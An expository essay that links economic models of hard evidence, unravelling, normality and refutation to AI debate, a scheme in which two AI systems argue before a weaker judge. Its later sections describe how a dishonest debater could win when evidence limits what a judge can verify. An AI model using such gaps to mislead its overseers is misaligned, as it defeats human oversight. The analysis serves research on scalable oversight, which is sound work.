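# Evidence structure conditions in economics and decomposable argument trees in AI debate

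## Hard evidence, competing senders and AI debate

People who make decisions often depend on others who know more and want a particular decision, as a buyer depends on a seller or a court on the parties before it. Economists call the person who knows the facts the sender and the person who decides the receiver. The state, written θ, describes all the facts that the senders know and the receiver does not. Since about 1980, economists have worked out what a receiver can learn when self-interested senders choose what to show.

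AI safety researchers have studied a similar situation, called AI debate, since 2018. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker model, who could not answer it alone. Researchers in both fields want to know when the less informed side learns the truth. Economists have mostly studied what the senders can prove, while AI researchers have mostly studied how to break a long argument into steps short enough to check.

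### Talk and evidence

A seller can say "this car runs well" about any car. Economists call such a message cheap talk, meaning that the sender loses nothing by sending it and can send it whatever the true state is. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the classic result on cheap talk in 1982. As *Argumentation with (Bounded) Rational Agents* (van Rooij and de Jaegher, 2013) summarises it, how much cheap talk can convey depends on how closely the sender's and receiver's preferences agree. When their interests are directly opposed, it conveys nothing, because the receiver does best to ignore it.

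Hard evidence is something a sender can present in some states but not in others. Bull and Watson (2002), in *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, give the example of a man on an archaeological expedition who has found a particular rare coin in state Y but not in state N. If he has the coin, he can show it or hide it, because nobody can search every place it might be, but he cannot show a coin he does not have. Bull and Watson observe that the existence of the evidence depends on the state, and that only the sender can choose whether to present it, so no rule of procedure can make that choice for him.

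An evidence structure lists, for each sender and each state, the set E(θ) of disclosures that are possible. For the coin, E(Y) = {coin, nothing} and E(N) = {nothing}. Reading the same list from the other side gives the content of a piece of evidence: T(e) is the set of states in which disclosure e is possible, and so it is what e proves. Here T(coin) = {Y}, and the coin proves that he found it. T(nothing) = {Y, N}, so empty hands prove nothing. A cheap-talk message is one whose T contains every state. (Where a sender holds several pieces of evidence, it also matters whether a single disclosure can prove as much as all of them together, a condition that Bull and Watson call normality.)

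So the finder can prove Y, but nobody can prove N. Even with this evidence structure fixed, what the receiver can conclude when the finder shows nothing depends on what the finder wants. If he gains when the receiver believes in the coin, he would have shown it, so the receiver can infer N. If he would rather hide it, say because he owes a museum half its value, he shows nothing in either state, and the receiver learns nothing.

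### Unravelling

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) developed the inference from silence into a general argument, which economists call unravelling. In a simple example, a product has four quality levels, 1 to 4, which a buyer thinks are equally likely. The seller knows the level and wants the highest price. She can prove any true lower bound on the quality and no false one, so a seller of level 3 can prove "at least 3" but not "at least 4", and T(at least 3) = {3, 4}. The buyer pays a price equal to the quality he expects.

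Suppose sellers of every level stay silent. The buyer pays the average, 2.5, so a seller of level 4 would do better to prove her level and get 4. Once the buyer expects this, he infers that a silent seller is level 1, 2 or 3 and pays the average of 2. A seller of level 3 would then rather prove her level too. This lowers the price for silent sellers to 1.5, so a seller of level 2 also discloses. In the end, only the worst seller has nothing to gain from disclosure, and the buyer pays a silent seller 1.

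Grossman makes the same argument using a box that may hold up to 100 apples. A buyer who reads "at least six" on the label concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven apples would have written seven. Milgrom calls this attitude "extreme skepticism". He proved that the salesman in his model conceals nothing relevant to the purchase in any sequential equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the buyer must respond sensibly to every possible report, including reports he did not expect. Without this requirement, there is another equilibrium in which the buyer resolves to ignore whatever he hears, so the salesman tells him nothing useful.

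This result depends heavily on the receiver's scepticism. Van Rooij and de Jaegher contrast the sceptical receiver with a credulous one, who takes each report at face value and infers nothing from its vagueness. In the four-level example, a credulous buyer pays 3.5 for "at least 3" and 2.5 for silence, so every seller below the top level can earn more than her product is worth without lying.

Unravelling also requires that in every state the sender has some disclosure that is unavailable in all worse states. She need not prove her exact level, since a tight lower bound is enough. But if a seller of level 3 could prove only "at least 2", even the most sceptical buyer could not tell her from a seller of level 2.

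The unravelling argument also breaks down when the receiver is unsure how much the sender knows. Van Rooij and de Jaegher credit Hyun Song Shin with the point that a vague report may come from a sender who is telling everything she knows. In the four-level example, if the seller has only an even chance of knowing the quality and cannot prove ignorance, silence comes from ignorant sellers as well as from those with something to hide. If informed sellers at levels 1 and 2 keep quiet, the expected quality given silence is about 2.17. Sellers at levels 3 and 4 still have a reason to speak, but those at level 2 do not, so the unravelling stops halfway. Milgrom acknowledged that his own model rests on a strong assumption, which is that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know" and can therefore detect any concealment.

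### A second sender

A receiver who relies on unravelling has to know what the sender wants and could have proved, and then has to reason through the argument. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985; journal version 1986) asked whether competition between senders could reduce these demands. They found that competition may be unnecessary when the receiver is well informed and strategically sophisticated, because unravelling already reveals the information. Competition is generally not enough for a receiver who is neither, but it can make up for the missing prior knowledge and sophistication if the senders' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, give the best-known result, that full revelation is the only equilibrium if in each state some sender wants that state known.

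This helps a credulous buyer, as adding a rival to the four-level example shows. The rival also knows the quality, gains when the buyer's estimate is low, and can prove any true upper bound. If the quality is 2, the seller proves "at least 2" and the rival proves "at most 2". The buyer combines the bounds and pays 2, without considering anyone's motives. Neither side gains by being vaguer, because a tighter bound always moves the estimate in the direction its sender wants.

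The rival's evidence matters here as much as the rival's motive. Someone eager to prove that the expedition found no coin has no evidence to show. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe a case in which competition makes disclosure worse for a related reason. Two drug companies each decide, before they know the results, whether to let consumers learn how well their own drug works. Each drug has a 20% chance of being highly effective. Half the consumers always buy the more promising drug, and the other half buy a drug only if it is more likely than not to be highly effective.

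If both companies reveal how effective their drugs are, each sells to 34% of consumers, and if neither does, each sells to 25%. But if only one reveals, it sells to 20% and its competitor sells to 40%. Each company therefore does better by hiding its drug's efficacy, whatever the other does, and consumers learn nothing. Full revelation would be an equilibrium if each company could also disclose the efficacy of the other's drug.

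### AI debate

Grossman confined his argument to facts that can be communicated and verified with almost no effort or expense, such as the weight of a diamond. He excluded facts such as a doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers, which a patient could appreciate only after about four years of medical school. AI debate is an attempt to handle this second kind of case, where the judge lacks the expertise to evaluate the claim directly.

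Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to evaluate directly. Two AI systems, the debaters, answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a judge less able than either decides who has won. The reward is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. Each statement answers the one before it, and the exchange follows a single path through a very large tree of possible arguments until it reaches a point that the judge can check. The judge is essential to this method. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes it from other methods called *debate*, in which several models discuss a problem and take a majority vote.

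*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. One AI system, the author, writes a large and complex change to a piece of software, and a second, the reviewer, checks it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The author traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer objects to one step, a call to a library (a package of ready-made code), claiming that the library does not behave as the author says. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version from the one documented. A person can then look up the version number and see who is right, without having read the rest of the change.

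In the economists' terms, nearly everything the two systems have said is cheap talk, and the version number is hard evidence. Irving and colleagues recognise the same need for hard evidence when they write that debaters can reveal parts of a large body of material to the judge only if what they reveal "cannot be a lie". They also use the example of a coin, where debating whether it landed heads or tails is pointless if the coin stays hidden.

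The version number settles only the last dispute, though. If the reviewer is wrong about it, the judge learns that one objection fails, but the code may still have other faults. To conclude that the code is correct, the judge has to assume that the reviewer chose the best objection available because it wanted to win. This is an inference from silence much like the buyer's, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not describe it this way, and it is open to the same doubt. A reviewer may fail to raise a fault because it does not know where the fault is.

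Theorists judge the rules of a debate by two properties. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, define them for a debater Alice, who defends a claim, and a debater Bob, who attacks it:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, Alice can win by arguing honestly and correctly, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, Bob can win with overwhelming probability by following the rules honestly, whatever Alice does.

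A judge can easily satisfy completeness alone by accepting every claim, or soundness alone by rejecting every claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a weaker form of soundness for their protocol. For each of Alice's strategies, Bob has a reply that keeps a dishonest Alice from profiting on average over many questions, but the reply may depend on her strategy. Li and colleagues give Bob a single strategy that works against all of Alice's strategies and on each individual question.

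Completeness and soundness also apply to the coin example, where the evidence alone limits what any rule can achieve. When the finder claims Y, the rule "believe him only if he shows the coin" is both complete and sound. No rule is both when he claims N, because a dishonest finder in state Y can say or show anything an honest finder could in state N. A judge who ever believes the honest finder must therefore also believe the dishonest one. Better debate rules cannot fix this as long as the finder is the only sender.

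With the software, the difficulty is different. The judge may be able to inspect any single line but has time for only a few, so the judge has to rely on how the debaters have divided the whole into parts. Li and colleagues make such a division precise by fixing a rule that computes the answer to a claim from the correct answers to its subclaims.

The remaining comparison is between what senders must be able to prove in each state for the receiver to learn the truth and how an argument must break into steps for a judge who has checked only one of them to be justified in trusting the conclusion.

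## Normality, or when one disclosure shows all a sender could prove

The man with the rare coin had only one thing to show. Many senders hold several pieces of evidence, and it matters whether they can present them all or have to choose. Economic models treat everything a sender presents, whether a single document or a whole folder, as one disclosure e, so E(θ) has to list every combination she could present. Normality is the condition that one of her possible disclosures proves everything that all of them together would prove, so having to choose doesn't limit what she can prove.

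### The definition

Bull and Watson define normality in terms of types. A sender's type is everything she privately knows, so if she knows all the facts, her type is the state θ. An evidence structure is normal if each type θ has a disclosure e* in E(θ) such that any type able to present e* can present everything that θ can. In symbols, if e* is in E(θ′), then E(θ) ⊆ E(θ′). They call e* the maximal evidence for θ.

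The coin structure is normal. In state Y the maximal evidence is the coin, since nobody in state N can show it. In state N the man's only option is to show nothing, so anyone who can show nothing has every option he has.

Barton Lipman and Duane Seppi had already published a very similar condition, called full reports, in 1995. They stated it in terms of what disclosures prove, requiring each θ to have some e* in E(θ) for which T(e*) equals the intersection of T(e) over all e in E(θ). This intersection contains the states that would remain possible if the receiver could see every disclosure available in θ.

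The two conditions agree. A state θ′ lies in the intersection exactly when every disclosure in E(θ) is also possible in θ′, that is, when E(θ) ⊆ E(θ′). Since e* is one of the disclosures in E(θ), every state in the intersection is also in T(e*). Normality adds that every state θ′ in T(e*) satisfies E(θ) ⊆ E(θ′) and therefore lies in the intersection, so the two sets are equal. Bull and Watson call the conditions "essentially equivalent" because Lipman and Seppi gave all senders the same evidence, while Bull and Watson's definition lets it differ between senders.

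### When a sender has to choose

A sender who may present any combination of her documents always has normal evidence, because she can hand over all of them. Bull and Watson point out that normality does not require this much freedom. Suppose a sender has no documents in one state and two documents in another, but may show only one. Either document proves that she is in the second state, so showing both would prove nothing more.

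A limit on time or on the number of items stops a sender from showing everything she could prove when each item rules out something different. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025), in *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, illustrate this with pianists. If the only question is whether someone can play, playing a sonata answers it, and the evidence is normal. But suppose some pianists play only classical music, some play only blues and some play both, and an audition leaves time for one piece. A pianist who plays both can prove that she plays classical music or that she plays blues, but not both.

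Bull and Watson use an abstract version of this case with three states. Q can stand for a classical piece and R for a blues piece, and the sender has to present exactly one.

| State | What the pianist can play | Possible disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| X | Classical only | E(X) = {Q} |
| Y | Both | E(Y) = {Q, R} |
| Z | Blues only | E(Z) = {R} |

The table gives T(Q) = {X, Y} and T(R) = {Y, Z}. The only state in both sets is Y, so the two pieces together would prove Y. Neither proves it alone, so the structure is not normal.

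Lipman and Seppi suggested that time limits, as in a debate, may restrict how many claims a party can prove, and Bull and Watson take this as one reason real evidence is sometimes not normal. AI debate has such a limit by design, since the judge checks only the point where the exchange ends.

### Evidence without a fixed meaning

To see what goes wrong in the three-state table, suppose the receiver commits in advance to how he will respond to whatever the sender says and shows. Economists call this set of rules a mechanism. The outcome function specifies the outcome the receiver wants in each state. A mechanism implements the outcome function if it has an equilibrium in which every state leads to the intended outcome.

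Suppose every pianist would rather be paid 1 than 0. A classical venue wants to pay pianists who can play classical music, so its outcome function gives 1 in X and Y and 0 in Z. If the venue paid a pianist in state Y for saying "Y" and playing R, a pianist in state Z could do the same and be paid too. The pianist in state Y therefore has to play Q, and the venue can simply pay for Q and not for R.

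A blues venue wants to pay a pianist 1 in states Y and Z and 0 in state X. The pianist in state Y now has to play R, because if she played Q, a pianist in state X could copy her.

So "the state is Y" is paired with Q at the classical venue and with R at the blues venue. Bull and Watson conclude that evidence in general "can have no fixed meaning". Q proves the same thing at both venues, since T(Q) is always {X, Y}. But a listener can often infer more than a disclosure proves, and that inference depends on the venue. At the classical venue, pianists in states X and Y both play Q. At the blues venue, only a pianist in state X plays Q, so a listener who hears it learns that she cannot play blues.

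A convention can make limited evidence more informative. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a model by Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty in which a product has several attributes, each high or low, and the seller has time to prove only one. In one equilibrium, the seller picks a high attribute at random. In another, she goes through the attributes in a fixed order and proves the first high one, so a buyer who sees proof of the fourth infers that the first three are low. She has no reason to skip ahead, because proof of a later attribute lowers the buyer's estimate. The buyer learns more in this equilibrium, but only because he knows the order she follows.

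### The two revelation results

In models without evidence, the revelation principle means that a receiver looking for a mechanism doesn't have to search through endless systems of messages. If some mechanism can implement an outcome function, he can also implement it by asking each sender for her type and choosing outcomes that give her no reason to lie.

Bull and Watson prove two versions of this principle for mechanisms in which all messages and disclosures come at the same time. Their Theorem 1, the weak revelation result, holds for any evidence structure. The receiver can implement any implementable outcome function with a mechanism in which each sender truthfully reports her type and presents some disclosure with it. The disclosure that accompanies the report "Y" may depend on the outcome function, as it did between the two venues.

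Theorem 2, the strong revelation result, requires normality. It shows that the disclosure accompanying the sender's report can always be the maximal evidence e*, whatever the receiver's goal. Reporting θ and presenting e* then always means that the sender declares her type to be θ.

The proof turns any working mechanism into one that uses maximal evidence. Suppose that type θ used to present some other disclosure, and that the receiver now gives her the same outcome for presenting her maximal evidence, e*. This would be a problem if it let another type pose as θ for the first time. But by normality, any type that can present e* can also present whatever θ presented before, so it could already have posed as θ under the old mechanism and had no incentive to do so.

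If there were time for two pieces, only a pianist in state Y could play both Q and R. That performance would be her maximal evidence, and she could give it at either venue. The classical venue would pay for any performance that included Q, and the blues venue for any that included R.

### From evidence to declarations

If each type has a standard disclosure, one might leave the evidence out of the model and describe only which types a sender can claim to be. Green and Laffont (1986) started with this kind of model in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*. They studied an agent whose possible messages depend on his true type, and characterised when the revelation principle remains valid.

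Their answer is the nested range condition. Let A(θ) be the set of types that θ can claim to be. The condition holds if A(θ) contains all of A(θ′) whenever θ′ is in A(θ). This means that possible imitation is transitive. If θ can pass for θ′, and θ′ can pass for θ″, then θ can pass for θ″.

*Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) adapts an example from Green and Laffont to show what happens without transitivity. Type 1 can pass for type 2, type 2 for type 3, and type 3 for type 1, but type 1 cannot pass for type 3 and type 3 cannot pass for type 2. All three want a good that the receiver wants to give only to types 1 and 2. If he gives it to anyone who passes for either of them, type 3 will get it by passing for type 1, so he has to give it only to those who pass for type 2. If he wants to give it to types 2 and 3 instead, he has to accept only those who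 pass for type 3. Type 2 must therefore claim to be type 2 in the first case and type 3 in the second, much as the pianist in state Y must change her piece.

Bull and Watson turn normal evidence into declarations by letting θ declare θ′ exactly when θ can present the maximal evidence for θ′. By normality, this means that θ holds all the evidence θ′ holds. If one sender holds all of a second sender's evidence, and the second holds all of a third's, then the first holds all of the third's. Imitation is therefore transitive, so normal evidence always yields declarations that satisfy the nested range condition.

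The converse depends on which message counts as the truth for each type, and Green and Laffont's model fixes that message in advance. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz (2023), in *Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence*, show that the nested range condition is then stronger than normality. In one of their examples, types 1 and 2 can each send message e1 or e2, while type 3 can send e1 or e3. The structure is normal, because e2 is maximal evidence for types 1 and 2, and e3 is maximal evidence for type 3. But if e1 is the "truthful" message for type 1, it doesn't distinguish him from type 3. A receiver who wants to reward only types 1 and 2 has to reward e2, so type 1 gets his reward by sending a message that the model counts as a lie. The problem disappears if telling the truth means presenting one's maximal evidence, as in Bull and Watson's translation.

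### Disclosures that match no declaration

The translation can still lose something, because a sender may have disclosures that are not maximal evidence for anyone. Bull and Watson's Theorem 3 shows that these extra disclosures cause no problem if there are at least two players and all of them know the state. If one player presents something that matches no declaration, the receiver can ignore him and rely on what the others declare.

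Bull and Watson give a counterexample with one sender, two types and three disclosures, where E(X) = {Q, R} and E(Y) = {R, S}. This structure is normal, since Q proves X and S proves Y. In the translation each type can declare only itself, so nobody can lie. Suppose there are two possible outcomes, each type prefers a different one, and the receiver wants to give each type the one it likes less. He can do this with declarations but not with the actual evidence, because both types can show R and he has to attach some outcome to it. Whichever outcome he picks, one type prefers it and will show R to get it.

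Bull and Watson handle such cases with a stronger condition. An evidence structure is strongly normal if it is normal and each sender has some minimal disclosure she could present whatever her type, such as handing over nothing. Their Theorem 4 shows that if the structure is strongly normal, adding a declaration ∅ that every type can make lets the receiver implement exactly the same outcome functions with declarations as with evidence.

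In the counterexample every type can present R, so the evidence was already strongly normal. The simplified model went wrong because it left out the option of not declaring a type. Adding ∅ restores this option, and the model then correctly predicts that the receiver will fail. The coin example does not need the extra declaration because everyone can show nothing, and showing nothing is the maximal evidence for state N. A man who shows nothing therefore in effect declares N.

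Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz identify two other ways to avoid the counterexample. If a court will enforce a contract that obliges the sender to present particular evidence, the receiver can rule out R by demanding Q from type X and S from type Y. Alternatively, if the receiver has a third outcome that both types dislike even more, he can threaten to impose it on anyone who shows R.

### Doing without normality

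Giving the sender more time can restore normality. Bull and Watson discuss a model by Raymond Deneckere and Sergei Severinov in which the sender can present only one document per period but has many periods. Deneckere and Severinov proved that the receiver can implement any implementable outcome function by having the sender announce her type and then present all her documents in turn. If the whole sequence counts as a single disclosure, the evidence is normal.

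Françoise Forges and Frédéric Koessler reached a similar result for several players. They also found a condition, minimal closure, under which one round of communication is enough. Minimal closure requires that a type with ways to distinguish itself from various other types also have a single way to distinguish itself from all of them. Bull and Watson observe that this is the same as normality. The pianist in state Y fails the condition because Q distinguishes her only from Z and R only from X. A second round would solve her problem if she could play another piece in it, but further rounds would not help if she were limited to one piece for the whole audition.

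Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz do without normality. The usual revelation principle assumes that every type has the same moves available, which is false when types hold different evidence. They therefore assume that any type can attempt any disclosure, but suffers a prohibitive loss of utility if she lacks the evidence for it. Presenting evidence then becomes an ordinary action, and Roger Myerson's general revelation principle from 1982 applies whether or not the evidence is normal. The sender reports her type, the mechanism recommends a disclosure, and the sender decides what to present. The outcomes must give her an incentive both to report honestly and to follow the recommendation.

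The recommendation may be random, which can achieve things no fixed request can. Suppose a third venue wants to pay only pianists who play both styles. It cannot always ask for Q, because a pianist in state X can play it, or always ask for R, because a pianist in state Z can play it. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a solution for the same three-state structure. When a sender claims to be in state Y, the receiver asks for Q or R with equal probability. He pays her $1 if she presents it and fines her $10 if she does not. They credit Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein with first seeing the value of such randomness.

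A pianist in state X who claims to be in Y loses $4.50 on average (half of $1 minus half of $10), so she does better to tell the truth and receive nothing. A pianist in state Y runs no risk because she can play either piece on request. In effect she shows that she can play both, although the receiver hears only one.

Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz prove that without the fine, when the receiver can only pay or not pay and can't enforce a contract, random requests fail in the three-state table. If he asks for Q with probability p, a pianist in state X who claims to be in Y gets paid with probability p. No p deters both her and a pianist in state Z, because deterring the first requires p = 0 and deterring the second requires p = 1.

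With two pieces, a fine as large as the prize is just enough to remove the gain from lying, but the required fine grows with the number of pieces. Suppose a claim depends on n pieces of evidence, the receiver asks for one at random, and a dishonest sender holds all but one. She is caught with probability 1/n, so the fine has to be at least n − 1 times the prize. For a claim that depends on 100 pieces, that means a fine of $99 for each $1 of the prize. The same arithmetic applies to a judge who checks one randomly chosen step of a long argument in which a single step is false. Ben-Porath and colleagues consider such large fines unnatural in many settings.

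Normality makes random requests unnecessary, since the receiver can always ask for e*. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz prove that no weaker condition on the evidence is enough for all preferences. If the evidence structure is not normal, there are preferences and an outcome function for which the receiver needs to randomise.

The receiver may still need a different kind of lottery when the evidence is normal but he cannot enforce a contract. In one of their examples, each of three types can prove its type or prove nothing. There are three outcomes, and each type values the outcome intended for it at 2, another at 3 and the third at 0. If the receiver always chose the same outcome for a sender who proves nothing, some type would prefer to prove nothing, because each outcome is worth 3 to some type. But an equal lottery over the three outcomes is worth only 5/3 to every type, so they all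 prefer to prove their type and receive 2.

### Normal evidence can prove nothing

The strong revelation result, in which senders report their types truthfully, applies only to outcome functions that some mechanism can implement. Normality does not guarantee that these include the ones the receiver cares about, so normal evidence may not be enough for the receiver to learn the truth and act on it.

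In the simplest case, every state allows only an empty disclosure. This structure is normal because each type's only disclosure shows all she could prove. The disclosure rules out no state, since T(nothing) contains all of them. If a lone sender always wants a higher payment, the receiver can do no better than to pay the same in every state. If he asks her to report the state, she loses nothing by answering truthfully, but only because he has promised to ignore her report.

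The same problem arises when some types can prove a great deal. For the seller who may not know the quality of her own product, unravelling stops halfway even though her evidence is normal. If she knows that the quality is level 3, "at least 3" proves everything she could prove, and if she knows nothing, silence does.

Economists often use a simple version of this structure called Dye evidence, after Ronald Dye, in which each sender either can prove her type completely or has no evidence. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz note that Dye evidence is normal, and Ben-Porath and colleagues show why disclosure does not unravel under it. Let v* be the value that the receiver expects when he sees no evidence. Senders who could prove a value below v* will hide it, so in equilibrium v* must equal the average value among senders who have no evidence or whose value is at most v*. Exactly one number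 satisfies this condition, and in the four-level example it is 2.17, the price the buyer pays when he sees no evidence.

Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz also show what a receiver can achieve with a single sender when the receiver can enforce contracts over evidence and randomise his requests. He can implement an outcome function exactly when no type prefers the outcome intended for another type whose evidence it fully holds. In the three-state table, he can therefore pay the pianist in state Y and refuse to pay in X and Z, because the pianist holds both pieces of evidence only in Y. He cannot do the reverse, because the pianist in Y can present any evidence available in X or Z.

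Under normality the receiver reaches this limit without randomising, but the limit depends on which types hold evidence that others lack. A lone sender may therefore leave the receiver ignorant even if her evidence is normal. If she faces an opponent who can refute false claims, she may be unable to hide the truth even if her evidence is not normal.

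## Partial provability and the refutation of false claims

Economists use the term "partial provability" for situations in which senders can prove some true statements about the state but not all of them. A sender who cannot prove the truth may still be able to disprove a lie. If another sender speaks first, that can be enough for the receiver to learn the truth, even from evidence that would tell him almost nothing if only one sender spoke.

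In *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, Lipman and Seppi (1992) studied senders who want the same decision from the receiver whatever the facts are, as in advertising, lobbying, political debates, trials and contests for control of a company. A lobbyist for a dam, for example, wants the dam whether or not the valley floods, so the receiver can't rely on her preferences to keep her honest. They found that full revelation is still possible in equilibrium, even when senders can prove very little and under surprisingly weak assumptions about what they want.

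### Robust inference

Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, model several senders who know the state and send messages to a receiver one after another. As Bull and Watson describe it, all the senders have the same set of possible messages in any given state. The receiver needs an inference rule, which is a rule for what to conclude from each possible sequence of messages. Lipman and Seppi call an inference rule robust if it leads him to the full truth even when he knows very little about the senders' preferences or strategies.

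This requires the receiver to know much less than unravelling does, because a receiver can assume the worst about a sender's silence only if he knows what the sender wants.

The receiver does need to know that the senders have conflicting preferences. Lipman and Seppi explain that this conflict guarantees someone will have an incentive to correct any mistaken inference. If there are two senders and their preferences do not depend on the state, the two must rank the receiver's possible conclusions in exactly opposite orders. If both preferred him to believe A rather than B, neither would correct him if he believed A when B was true. Three senders can conflict without any two having exactly opposite rankings. If they rank three conclusions ABC, BCA and CAB, then for every possible mistake, at least one sender would prefer that the receiver believe the truth.

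Lipman and Seppi gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a robust rule to exist, and concluded that "surprisingly little provability" is needed when the receiver knows only that the senders' preferences conflict. Bull and Watson consider robust inference a stronger requirement than they need, since one rule has to work across a wide range of preferences.

### A trial with one piece of evidence

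Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, illustrates the idea with a trial over damages. The plaintiff's lawyer wants a large award and the defendant's lawyer wants a small one. Both know the true damages, but only the defendant's lawyer has evidence. He can pick one incorrect figure and prove that the damages do not equal it.

The plaintiff's lawyer speaks first and names a figure. The defendant's lawyer then presents one piece of evidence and names his own figure. The judge accepts the plaintiff's figure unless the defendant's evidence refutes it, in which case the judge accepts the defendant's.

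Suppose the damages in the example can be $1 million, $2 million or $3 million, and the truth is $2 million. If the plaintiff's lawyer says $3 million, her opponent proves "not $3 million" and says $1 million, and the judge awards $1 million. If she says $1 million, he lets it stand. But if she says $2 million, he can't refute it, because nobody can prove a true figure false. She therefore does best to tell the truth, and the judge awards the right amount.

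The judge never sees a proof that the damages are $2 million. At most, the defendant's lawyer proves that they are not $1 million or not $3 million, which is irrelevant once his opponent has claimed $2 million. Her figure is credible because he would have refuted it if he could.

The contrast with a single sender is sharper when there are more possible figures. Suppose there are 100, each proof rules out only one, and only the defendant's lawyer speaks. He wants the lowest award whatever the true figure is. Whichever disclosure earns him that award, he can present it in 99 of the 100 states, so the judge can separate at most one figure from the others. When an opponent speaks first, the same evidence is enough for the judge to learn the exact figure.

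Lipman points out that the judge reaches the right answer without knowing the lawyers' preferences or the range of possible damages. The judge only has to recognise whether a piece of evidence contradicts the figure the first lawyer named. AI debate relies on a similar division of labour, in which the judge accepts a large claim after checking one small point that an opponent chose to dispute.

The order of speaking matters too. If the defendant's lawyer went first, his opponent would have no evidence to answer him with, and the judge would be no better off than if only one lawyer spoke. Lipman adds that the judge cannot learn the truth if both lawyers speak at once.

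An example with three possible damages figures shows why. When the damages are $1 million, the defendant's lawyer must choose between proving "not $2 million" and "not $3 million" before he knows what his opponent will say. Suppose he says $1 million and proves "not $3 million", while she falsely says $2 million. The judge would see and hear the same thing if the damages were $2 million and he was the one lying. An award above $1 million would reward her lie in the first case, and an award below $2 million would reward his lie in the second, so every possible award rewards a lie in at least one case. If he proves "not $2 million" instead, the same problem arises when she says $3 million. If he heard her claim first, he would know which figure to disprove.

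### When an opponent can refute every lie

In *Implementation with partial provability*, Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012) define a disclosure as refuting the state θ′ if it lies outside E(θ′), the set of disclosures that could be presented in θ′. When the true state is θ, a sender can therefore refute θ′ if and only if E(θ) is not a subset of E(θ′).

The rare coin example shows that refutation alone cannot deal with every lie. Suppose the finder has a colleague with opposite interests, who also knows whether the coin exists and can fetch it if it does. If the finder has the coin and claims N, the colleague can refute him by producing it. But if the finder has no coin and claims Y, the colleague cannot refute him, because nothing proves N. The receiver has to deal with this second lie by refusing to believe Y unless the finder shows the coin.

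So each claim may need backing, which its speaker must be able to present if the claim is true. If a liar can present the same backing, the opponent must be able to refute the claim. For two senders who have the same evidence and each speak once, this leads to the following condition, which is an elementary result derived here and not a quotation of Lipman and Seppi's theorem.

The **refutability condition** is that every state θ′ has a backing s(θ′) in E(θ′) such that, for every other state θ in which s(θ′) is possible, E(θ) contains a disclosure that is not in E(θ′).

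If the condition holds, the receiver can use this rule. He believes the first sender's claim if it comes with the right backing and the second sender does not refute it. Otherwise he believes the second sender's claim, so long as it is consistent with the evidence he has seen.

An honest first sender always has the backing for her claim, and no evidence can refute a true claim, so she can ensure that the receiver learns the truth. If she lies, either she lacks the backing and the receiver turns to her opponent, or she has it and the condition guarantees that her opponent has a refutation. In both cases the opponent can tell the receiver the truth, so he will accept another outcome only if he likes it at least as much. Since the two senders have opposite preferences, she cannot gain by lying, and she does worse if the receiver ends up believing anything but the truth.

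The condition is also necessary for a receiver who knows only that the senders' interests are opposed. Suppose it fails for some state θ′, and the first sender likes the conclusion θ′ best while the second likes it least. For the receiver to learn the truth in θ′, the first sender must be able to say and show something that no reply from her opponent can overturn. But because the condition fails, there is another state θ in which she can show the same thing and her opponent can disclose nothing that he couldn't also disclose in θ′. He therefore can't overturn her claim in θ either, so she can convince the receiver of θ′ when it is false.

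The condition is simpler to state when the senders share the same evidence, but the argument works without this assumption. If their evidence differs, the backing has to come from the first sender's evidence and the refutation from the second's. In Lipman's trial, the first speaker has no backing to offer, but she doesn't need any because her opponent can refute every false figure. Ben-Porath and Lipman list shared evidence as one of the assumptions that limit Lipman and Seppi's analysis. The others are conflicting preferences and, for the most part, the restriction to senders who speak only once, in sequence.

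### Different evidence is not always enough

It is not enough for every state to have a different evidence set, as the three-state table of pianists shows. The pianist has E(X) = {Q}, E(Y) = {Q, R} and E(Z) = {R}, where Q is a classical piece and R is a blues piece.

Suppose two agents both know which of two styles a musician can play, and both have recordings of her playing. Each may play one recording to a venue. The first wants the venue to believe that she plays both styles, and the second wants it to believe anything else.

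In state X, the first agent falsely claims that the state is Y and backs the claim with Q. The second agent has only Q, and he cannot use it to refute the claim because Q would also exist in Y. If the venue requires R as the backing for Y instead, the first agent cannot back the lie in X, but he can in Z, where he can present R and the second agent has only R. No choice of backing works for Y, so the condition fails even though all three states have different evidence sets.

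A claim is easy to refute when it implies that certain evidence does not exist, because the opponent need only produce that evidence. If the first agent falsely claimed X when the truth was Y, his opponent could refute him by playing R, which could not exist if X were true. But neither recording can refute a false claim of Y, because a pianist who plays both styles could have produced either one.

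If the venue knew the agents' preferences, it could avoid this problem by asking the agent who dislikes the conclusion Y to go first. In state Y he has to play either Q or R, and the other agent can then play the missing one. Together the two recordings prove Y. In X and Z the second speaker has nothing new to add, so the venue learns the truth in every state. A receiver who doesn't know the agents' preferences cannot choose the order this way, and a robust rule has to work even when the agent who wants Y speaks first.

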